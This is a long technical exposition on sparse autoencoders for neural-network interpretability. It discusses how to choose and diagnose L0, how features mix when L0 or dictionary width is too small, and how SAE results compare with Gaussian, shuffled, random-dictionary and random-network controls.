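Nobody imposed a penalty on the visual cortex. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice as the animals viewed natural images. The eigenvalues fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1, like those of the dense autoencoders. Their method compares responses to repeated presentations of the same images, which removes noise that is independent of the image. An ordinary analysis would count that noise as additional dimensions and make the spectrum look flatter. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent near 1 in macaques, though from only 166 neurons.

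An exponent near 1 is theoretically interesting because if the eigenvalues fell much more slowly, fine details of the image would account for so much of the variance that nearly identical images could produce very different activity. The sparse autoencoders behaved roughly this way, assigning separate neurons to separate patches of the space of images. The mouse cortex seems to use about as many dimensions as it can while still responding smoothly to changes in the image.

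Yet responses in the same part of the brain are sparse by another measure. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* describes recordings from anaesthetised mice, typically of about 560 neurons at a time, in which each natural image activated only a small part of the population. The comparison is imperfect because the animals and conditions were different, and because sparsity here means few active neurons, not few active features. Still, the result is consistent with the derivation, in which neurons that respond rarely produce a steep spectrum if they respond together or have very unequal variances.

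The Gaussian cloud is a code that is flat but not sparse, and the dense autoencoders are codes that are neither, so there are now examples of every combination of flatness and sparsity.

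## Setting the sparsity: how many features are active at once

A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ has 32 active latents on every input, even if the activations are random noise, so its low L0 is not evidence that the information is sparse. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied a BatchTopK SAE to a network that designs molecules, and its code includes automatic checks that the average L0 equals $k$. Any other value would mean a programming error.

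### What the designs leave to the data

In designs with a penalty, researchers don't set L0 directly, so it looks more like a measurement. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight kinds of SAE on OthelloGPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Their L0 at default settings ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. One design could only produce an L0 between 16 and 183, however strong its penalty.

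With TopK, the data determine only which latents are active, their values and the remaining error. BatchTopK fixes only the average L0, and only during training. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest active value from each of several batches. The average L0 on new data can then differ from $k$, so one could compare it between two sets of texts, though only relative to the $k$ chosen for training.

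An L1 penalty doesn't fix the number of active latents, but it can shrink their values considerably. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a penalty strong enough to bring L0 down to about 22 on a language model also shrank the values by about 25%. A poor reconstruction at low L0 may therefore be due to shrinkage. To check this, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active after training and re-optimised only their values. Reconstruction improved noticeably, but this closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK.

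A few designs try to derive L0 from the data. Top-AFA, from *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), activates latents until the norm of their values roughly matches the norm of the activation vector. The two norms would be equal if the active directions were orthogonal, so Top-AFA replaces the choice of L0 with the assumption that they are nearly orthogonal. In a comparison reported in *ClasSAE* (2026), Top-AFA arrived at an L0 of about 1,184, while the experimenters had set most of the other designs to about 380.

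### The curve of explained variance against L0

We can measure how quickly the reconstruction improves as L0 rises by training a separate SAE at each of several L0 values, with the same width, design and training data, and plotting explained variance against L0. Changing $k$ in a single trained SAE is not a substitute. When Gao and colleagues tried this with TopK, the error fell slightly just above the training value of $k$, then became much worse as $k$ increased further.

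The SAE design must stay the same across comparisons because it shifts the whole curve of variance explained against L0. In the *ClasSAE* comparison, TopK explained 97.0% of the variance and JumpReLU 98.6% at an L0 of about 380, while a standard SAE explained 89.9% at an L0 of 346.

An idealised calculation shows what the curve could look like. It assumes activations in 1,000 dimensions and a dictionary that contains the right directions. In two sparse codes, each input activates exactly 20 of 1,000 orthogonal features. The active features are equally strong in one code, while in the other their strengths are exponentially distributed, so a few are much stronger than the rest. In a dense code, each input has a normally distributed amount of each of the 1,000 directions, and the dictionary contains both signs of each direction. All three codes have a flat geometry.

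| Active latents | Sparse, equal strengths | Sparse, unequal strengths | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 81% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 96% | 8% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

With equal strengths, explained variance rises in a straight line, then bends sharply at the true L0. With unequal strengths, the ten weakest active features hold only 4% of the variance, so the bend almost disappears, even though the code is just as sparse. The bend is even less clear if the number of active features varies between inputs or the dictionary lacks some of them. A clear bend at a small L0 is therefore good evidence for a sparse code, but a smooth curve is weak evidence for a dense one.

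Curves from language models tend to be smooth. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it reduces to an unexplained fraction of roughly

$$U(k) \approx 0.50\,k^{-0.23} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

This gives 42% at $k=32$, 37% at 64, 34% at 128 and 30% at 256. Each doubling removes about a tenth of the remaining error, so no value of $k$ stands out. The formula holds only for $k$ well below $d$. Either a sparse code with very many unequal features or a partly dense code could produce such a curve. The curve is more informative when compared with the one for Gaussian data with the same covariance.

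Explained variance counts every direction equally, whether or not the network uses it. The second curve to plot is therefore the rise in the network's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. If 32 latents preserve most of the variance but the loss rises sharply, the reconstruction is missing something the network uses to make its predictions.

The usual summary of this test overstates how good an SAE is. It compares the rise in loss with the rise from setting the activation to zero, which damages the model so much that even poor reconstructions score well. By this measure, Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but the resulting loss was that expected of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The two curves can also rank SAEs differently. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and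 colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at $k = 16$, 32 and 64, but harmed predictions less only at $k = 16$.

### How a low L0 mixes two features

So far we have assumed that the dictionary contains the true directions. But when L0 is too low, training can lower the loss by moving the dictionary away from them.

Suppose two features have orthogonal directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ and strength 1. Feature 1 is active alone on 20% of inputs, feature 2 alone on 20%, both on 40%, and neither on the remaining 20%. If a TopK SAE with $k=1$ has two latents, along $w_1$ and $w_2$, it reconstructs single features perfectly but has a squared error of 1 whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4.

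Now tilt the first latent towards the second feature, so that $v_1 = \cos\theta\,w_1 + \sin\theta\,w_2$. The error on inputs with only feature 1 rises from 0 to $\sin^2\theta$. On inputs with both features, it falls from 1 to $1-\sin 2\theta$. The average is

$$E(\theta) = 0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.4\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

which is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 4$, at an angle of about 38 degrees. The error there is only 0.088. The latent now has a component of 0.79 along feature 1 and 0.62 along feature 2, so it represents neither cleanly. If $k$ were 2, the true directions would already have an error of zero and the tilt would bring no benefit.

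In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) prove a general version of this for SAEs without offsets. If some inputs have more than $k$ active features, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

### *Sparse but Wrong* in toy models and language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect on artificial activations whose features they knew. The smallest model had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative,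 the component was negative too. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

The theorem requires only that features sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated, and without offsets the mixing it predicts is always positive. In the experiments, however, the mixing disappeared at zero correlation and was negative for negatively correlated features. This is likely because the trained SAEs have offsets, which can absorb a missing feature's average contribution and leave only its correlation with the others for the SAE to use.

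A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also set to 11, it again found the true features. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. At 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. Setting L0 too high doesn't push the SAE away from the true features the way setting it too low does, but it leaves spare latents that can share a signal in many equivalent ways.

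At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had 4.88. This is the most important result for the sparsity question because it shows that mixed latents at low L0 explain more variance than the true features would, which makes a code look sparser than it is. It also makes the curve a poor way to choose between SAEs at low L0, since a correct dictionary would score worse than one with mixed latents.

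*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same conflict in a much larger artificial data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Making the features more strongly correlated raised explained variance but slightly lowered the accuracy with which latents detected individual features. The SAE design with the best explained variance also had poor latents. It selects latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the remaining activation, so it could exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions.

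#### A diagnostic for the right L0

If latents share components of the same features, their directions should overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose to measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the $m$ decoder directions,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(v_i,v_j)\right|$$

and to look for the L0 at which it is lowest. In the 50-feature model the minimum was at the true value of 11. It stayed roughly there when they squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped too. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. The right L0 thus depends partly on the width of the dictionary.

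Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a second indication with JumpReLU, where L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty settings. This plateau is closer to a discovered sparsity than any single value would be, because it hardly depends on which setting the experimenter chooses.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat over a long range of L0 but rose sharply when L0 was low. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a few latents can identify a property of the text, was also highest at an L0 of about 200. For layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the published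 SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

If this is right, a typical token in these models activates a few hundred latents. That is still sparse, since 200 is 0.6% of the dictionary, but it's several times the common choice of 32. The agreement with probing supports the estimate, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stress that it is imperfect, especially at high L0, and recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The toy models were also built with sparse features. A minimum indicates the best L0 if the code is sparse, but it could appear for other reasons if the code isn't.

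There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. In Gemma SAEs, most projections of activations onto the latents were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, as cleaner latents would produce, but a separate group of projections had very large values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent might explain why it kept more of its probing performance at high L0.

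It also matters whether L0 goes down or up during training. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 found the true features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. A sweep that reuses SAEs from one setting to the next should therefore go from high L0 to low.

### Too few latents

A dictionary with too few latents also mixes features, even when L0 is right. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with two features and an SAE that has one latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more frequent one, and the decoder's offset absorbed the average of the other. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent mixed them.

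The size of the mixture follows from the same calculation as before. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 on a fifth of those. The best single direction satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2\times 0.05/(0.25-0.05) = 0.5$, so its component along feature 2 should be 0.24 times its component along feature 1. Chanin and colleagues observed about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent was active on exactly the same inputs as a clean one. It did help when the features were only positively correlated, because mixing then made the latent active more often.

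One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE, continues training, and measures how far the old latents move along the directions of the new ones. It subtracts the movement along random directions and compares the result with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. In Gemma-2-2b, hedging was most severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. Varying L0 between about 5 and 200 affected hedging much less than varying the dictionary width.

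A wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely, in which a general latent stops activating whenever a more specific one is active. The latent for American cities might not activate on "Detroit" because a Detroit latent already includes the general direction. One active latent then represents two features, so L0 is lower than the number of features in use.

### Composed features under an L1 penalty

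With an L1 penalty, the true directions can have a higher loss than other directions, even when they reconstruct every input perfectly. Suppose that each input has one of two colours and one of two shapes, stored in two dimensions. The colours are at $+1$ and $-1$ on the horizontal axis, and the shapes are at $+1$ and $-1$ on the vertical axis. The colour's strength $x$ and the shape's strength $y$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If an SAE has latents along these four directions, its latent values sum to $x+y$, which averages 1.

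Now rotate all four latents by 45 degrees, so that each represents a combination such as "red square". The reconstruction is still exact, but the sum becomes

$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}+\frac{|x-y|}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,\max(x,y)$$

which averages 0.94. The L1 penalty is therefore 6% lower for the composed latents. Researchers who trained SAEs on toy models of this kind in 2024 found the diagonal directions almost every time. If colour and shape always have the same strength, the saving is 29%, and L0 falls from 2 to 1. In that case it is debatable whether the SAE has made a mistake, because the activations contain only the four combinations and no trace of separate colours and shapes.

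Inputs with only one feature favour the true directions, because representing a colour alone takes activations that sum to $\sqrt2\,x$ with the rotated latents, compared with $x$ with the true directions. With four latents, the true directions have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain only a colour or only a shape. The danger is therefore greatest for features that nearly always occur together. For these, a low L0 may mean that the dictionary contains whole combinations, as in the local code with one neuron per coloured shape.

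### What to report

A single L0 value is never enough. A useful range runs from well below the bend in $c_{\text{dec}}$ to well above it, for example from 16 to 512, doubling each time, and stays well below $d$. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 latents became worse at detecting known properties at an L0 of 512, which is two thirds of that model's 768 dimensions.

For each value, the report should give the autoencoder's width and design, the explained variance outside any dominant component, the rise in the network's prediction loss, $c_{\text{dec}}$, and how much the number of active latents varies across tokens. The high end of the range deserves as much attention as the low end, because strong sparsity can remove concept-related variation that is spread over many small coordinates, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues for reasoning.

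## Comparing with data and models that lack the structure

Suppose an SAE explains 90% of the variance of some activations with an L0 of 20. To judge whether this is evidence of a sparse code, we need to know how much variance the same procedure explains in data with no features. The SAE picks its 20 latents separately for each input from a dictionary of thousands, and this freedom alone can let it explain much of the variance of such data.

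### How much variance comes for free

If we scale an input from the 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud to length 1, its dot product with each of the 3,200 random unit vectors in a dictionary is roughly normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The largest of the 3,200 dot products is usually about 0.35, so the best-matching vector accounts for about $0.35^2 \approx 0.12$ of the input's squared length.

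Now subtract that part and pick the direction that best matches what remains. If every pick removes an eighth of the remainder, the unexplained share after 20 picks is

$$\left(1-\tfrac18\right)^{20} \approx 0.07$$

so about nine tenths of the variance is explained, although the data contain nothing to find. This is only a heuristic. It treats the remainder after each pick as a fresh random vector, whereas the dictionary stays the same and its best matches have already gone, so later picks probably remove a little less. The conclusion hardly depends on this, because removing a tenth each time would still leave only 12%.

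Dictionary size matters a great deal here. Twenty fixed orthogonal axes explain 20% of this cloud's variance, and the 20 largest of its 100 coordinates, chosen anew for each input, explain 65%. The increase from 65% to about 90% comes from having 3,200 overlapping directions to choose from.

An SAE does worse than greedy picking because its encoder works in one step. It computes all the dot products at once and can't take account of what the other chosen latents already explain. A rough estimate for random directions is easy to derive. Let $c_i$ be the dot product of the scaled input with the $i$-th chosen direction, and let $S = \sum_i c_i^2$. If the parts of the chosen directions that point away from the input are independent, and we rescale the whole reconstruction as well as possible, the explained share is

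$$\frac{S}{1+S}$$

The 20 largest of the 3,200 dot products have an average square of about 0.08, so $S$ is about 1.6 and the explained share is about 62%. Training the directions might raise the share somewhat.

Both estimates change with the dimension, the width and L0. For instance, the earlier comparison used 1,000 dimensions and a much smaller dictionary relative to the dimension, and there 20 latents explained only 14% of the variance in the dense code. There is no general threshold above which explained variance counts as evidence, so each experiment needs its own control.

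### What each control rules out

| Control | What it keeps | What the real result must beat it to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | The eigenvalue spectrum | The spectrum and the dictionary's size are enough |
| Shuffled activations | The spectrum and the distribution of each coordinate | A few unusual coordinates are enough |
| A randomly initialised network | The text, the tokens and the architecture | Training contributed nothing |
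| An SAE with frozen random directions | The real activations, the width and L0 | Any large dictionary would do |
| Clustering or principal components at an equal budget | The real activations | A simpler description would do |

Some controls replace the model's activations with Gaussian data, shuffled activations or activations from a random network, each of which keeps more of the real structure than the one before. Other controls keep the real activations but replace the sparse autoencoder's dictionary with frozen directions or clustering.

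To make the Gaussian control, one draws $x = \mu + C^{1/2}g$, where $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the real activations and $g$ is a vector of independent standard normals. One then trains a new SAE on these samples, with the same design, width, L0 and number of inputs as the SAE trained on the real activations. Reusing that SAE would make the test too lenient, because it would do badly on any kind of data it had not seen. Any dominant component has to be removed first, or both SAEs will explain nearly all the variance. A stricter control also matches the lengths of the real activation vectors, because variation in length can look like weak evidence of sparse features.

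Shuffling randomly reassigns each coordinate's values across inputs, independently of the other coordinates. Doing this neuron by neuron destroys the correlations between neurons, which usually flattens the covariance spectrum and makes the control harder to compress for a reason unrelated to sparsity. Rotating the data onto the principal axes, shuffling there and rotating back is better because it preserves the covariance. Shuffling can still preserve a sparse code, though. If the features are independent and lie along the axes used for shuffling, the shuffled data have the same distribution as the original. Better results on the real data than on the shuffled data are therefore informative, but equal results don't show that the code is dense.

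### Clustering, and two definitions of explained variance

The simplest sparse description sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. This is a dictionary with one active latent per input, at a fixed strength. It tests whether activations are *sums* of features, because a code with a separate direction for every situation would not need to add features together.

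In a weekend experiment described in *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, stefanhex tried this with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as ordinary SAEs but less than the better designs. The clustering and SAE results fell roughly on one line on a logarithmic plot, and stefanhex considered them evidence neither for nor against SAEs. According to a reply, a TopK SAE on GPT-2 needed only about four active latents to do as well as clustering.

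The 72% of variance explained by clustering is far more than clustering could explain on a round Gaussian cloud, which has equal variance in every direction. By a standard result in information theory, $K$ cluster centres can explain at most $1-K^{-2/d}$ of the variance of such a cloud in $d$ dimensions, which is less than 4% for 16,384 centres in 512 dimensions. Clustering can explain much more when a few directions dominate. Eight centres along a single normally distributed axis explain about 97% of the variance on that axis, so in a layer where one component holds 90% of the total variance, eight clusters would explain about 87% of the total. The clustering result therefore shows that these activations are far from a round cloud, but it could come largely from a few dominant directions.

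The first version of the experiment made clustering look better than it was, mainly because it compared two different quantities under one name. The unexplained share can be a ratio of averages or an average of ratios:

$$U_A = \frac{\sum_n \|x_n-\hat x_n\|^2}{\sum_n\|x_n-\mu\|^2}, \qquad U_B = \frac1N\sum_n\frac{\|x_n-\hat x_n\|^2}{\|x_n-\mu\|^2}$$

The experiment used $U_A$, while the published SAE figures came from SAEBench, a set of SAE evaluations that used $U_B$. The two can differ greatly when a few tokens have massive activations. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 0.3, and one token has a squared distance of 1,000 and a squared error of 1. Then $U_A$ is 3% and $U_B$ is 30%, so the same reconstruction explains 97% or 70% of the variance, depending on the definition. A control can be compared with the SAE figures only if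 both use the same definition.

### Frozen random directions

#### Artificial features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations almost identical to the 3,200-feature code, except that the features' strengths varied slightly. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct L0 of 20. The Matryoshka design trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

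When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The 67% is only slightly more than the roughly 62% that random directions should explain on a structureless cloud of the same dimension.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves training less room for alternative solutions. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Even if the encoder used the true directions, interference would give each feature's dot product a standard deviation of about 0.45, around an average of 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would exceed 1 by chance, and only about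 seven of the 20 largest dot products would belong to active features. The compressed-sensing estimate of the number of dimensions needed, $k\ln(n/k)$, is about 101, and the space has 100. This code is therefore near the limit of what any method could read, so the three designs that failed on it might still work on sparser or less crowded activations.

In a second version of the data, the features had very unequal frequencies, from about one input in 16 to three in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

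These percentages count every feature equally, but a feature's contribution to explained variance depends on how often it occurs. Here, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and lose very little explained variance, so a control that compares only reconstruction can't reveal the omission. In the more strongly correlated data of *SynthSAEBench*, TopK again recovered features best. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, yet the others still explained 77 to 84% of the variance.

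#### Real activations

For language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that training could only partly adjust:

- *Frozen Decoder* keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values, while training adjusts the encoder.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder* lets each decoder direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value.
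- *Frozen Encoder* keeps the encoder directions random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. Three tests measured more than reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most, and another tried to predict from the description which new passages would activate it. Sparse probing used only the best latent for each property. The causal editing test, RAVEL, transferred latent values between entities to change one attribute without changing others. For example, an edit might aim to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

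The headline comparisons put the random baselines close to the fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all of these. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs, are more mixed:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
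|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result comes from the Frozen Decoder and the causal editing result from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The Frozen Encoder, whose latents respond to random projections, did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. In statistical tests across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good.

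"Soft-frozen" latents can also move further than the name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a latent with a component of 0.6 along a true feature is far more aligned with it than a random vector would typically be. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature is almost certain to lie outside the allowed range of every latent, but a latent can detect a feature without pointing exactly along it. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible perpendicular component to 0.31, lowered explained variance from 79% to 69% and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing score barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.64.

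Probing and causal editing have their own weaknesses as tests. Probing selects the best match among 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of these will match almost any property by chance. On Llama, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, so a useless SAE evidently gets about 0.49 at that layer. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527.

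Explained variance is the most relevant column for the question of sparsity, and it is higher for learned directions than for frozen ones. When the frozen directions were uniformly random, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 40 to 46% of the variance in Gemma and 27 to 29% in Llama. The formula $S/(1+S)$, applied to round Gaussian clouds with the same dimensions, widths and L0, gives 41% and 30%. The agreement may be partly luck, since real activations aren't round and training adjusted the baseline's encoder. Still, it suggests that uniformly random directions explain little more variance in real activations than they would in data without structure.

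Drawing the random directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance raised the share explained at layer 12 of Gemma to 57%. This baseline is fairer because it no longer wastes latents on directions with little variance. The fully trained SAE left 15% unexplained, compared with 43% for this baseline, so learned directions describe the activations much better than random ones at the same L0. But they might also do so on Gaussian data, where training can adapt a dictionary to an uneven spectrum. The baselines did not include an SAE fully trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance, which would settle this question.

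### A task on which random dictionaries fail

Other tests separate learned and random dictionaries far more clearly. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAEs to match entries between symbolic systems, for example a theorem in one proof assistant (a program for writing machine-checked mathematics) with the same theorem in another. Their method runs each entry through Gemma-2-9B, averages its latent values over tokens, and gives rare latents more weight by multiplying latent $f$ by

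$$\log\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{df}(f)}$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $\mathrm{df}(f)$ is the number on which the latent is active. The entry with the most similar direction counts as the match.

The control was a random encoder with the same number of latents (131,072), the same weighting, and a threshold that gave it nearly the same average L0 (123 versus 128). The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. Each correct match scores 1 if it ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, and these values are then averaged.

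| Task | Original activations | Whitened | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Categories, NELL to DBpedia | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
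| Categories, YAGO to Wikidata | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Terms, Chinese to English | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat their claim as supported if the SAE significantly beat the random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It did so on 16 of the 17 they eventually tested and tied on C# programs. The random dictionary was also worse than the original activations on every task. Whitening was a stronger baseline, matching or slightly beating the SAE on the two tasks with categories from knowledge graphs, but it was far behind on the harder theorem tasks and nearly useless across languages.

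This result conflicts less with the frozen baselines than it seems to. Sparse probing needs only one good latent out of tens of thousands, and a random dictionary can contain one by chance. Matching compares whole sets of active latents, so a few good ones don't help. The random dictionary here was also entirely untrained, whereas every frozen baseline had either a trained encoder or a trained decoder. Its number of active latents varied more, with a median of only 50, and 11% of its latents never activated on the sample used to set the threshold. A random code that matched the SAE's distribution more closely might do somewhat better.

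Without the weighting, the SAE did worse than the original activations on most tasks, and worse than an unweighted random dictionary on the Chinese terms and Metamath. The weighting greatly improved the SAE's results, but it hardly helped the random dictionary and sometimes harmed it. The SAE evidently puts widely shared properties and specific ones into different latents, so discarding the common latents leaves something useful. This is strong evidence that the learned directions aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence of sparsity, because a dictionary could separate common from specific information even if each activation also had a dense part.

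### Networks that have learned nothing

All the evidence so far could concern the text rather than the network. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper that later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five cases:

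- *Trained* is the ordinary model.
- *Step 0* is the same model at its original initialisation, before any training.
- *Re-randomised, including embeddings* replaces every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- *Re-randomised, excluding embeddings* does the same but keeps the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.
- *Control* is the trained model with a new Gaussian vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word gets a different vector every time it occurs.

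The TopK SAEs had 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and were trained on residual stream activations from 100 million tokens. For the interpretability score, a language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage.

The trained and random models had similar interpretability scores in many settings, while the control was near chance. The differences were larger in small models than in large ones. Explained variance was also similar for the trained and random networks, but was often far lower for the control. Results were similar in some runs with a billion training tokens, at other widths, and at an L0 of 16. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse, yet had similar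 interpretability scores.

The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than Step 0 did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising kept the size of the trained weights, which may differ greatly from the size at initialisation. The trained network might therefore look special next to a random network with small weights merely because of the difference in scale. Prediction loss isn't a useful basis for comparing the networks either, because a random network predicts badly with or without the SAE.

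#### Latents for single tokens

The obvious reply is that the SAEs found different things. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and a latent that is active on one word is very easy to describe and recognise. Heap and colleagues examined this with an entropy. For each latent, they added up its activation on each distinct token in its most strongly activating passages and converted the totals to shares $p_t$:

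$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The entropy is 0 if the latent is active on only one token, and $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ if its activation is spread equally over eight tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise across layers. It was high at every layer in the control, where no latent could respond to a consistent word vector.

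Entropy separated the trained network from the random ones most clearly when combined with the interpretability score. In the random networks, latents that covered many different tokens were usually hard to explain, but some of those in the trained network had accurate descriptions. One latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B was active on "trainers", whether the word meant people, shoes or simulators. By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained model was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies.

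Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but couldn't make sense of most of the others, and their interpretability scores did separate the trained model from the random one. Single-token latents may also explain the effect of model size. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The SAE for the 6.9-billion-parameter model had about 260,000 latents, enough for several per token, while the SAE for the 70-million-parameter model had about 33,000, too few for every token to have its own.

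The reply answers the charge that SAEs find meaningless patterns, but it doesn't show that explained variance is evidence of learning. A layer that gives each of 50,000 tokens its own fixed vector has a very sparse code, much like the rotated one-hot code but with many more directions than dimensions. An SAE that reconstructs these vectors well has found real sparsity, but the network didn't have to learn that sparsity.

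#### Can a random network create sparsity?

Random weights could produce activations that look sparse either by preserving a sparse code in the input or by making dense input look sparser.

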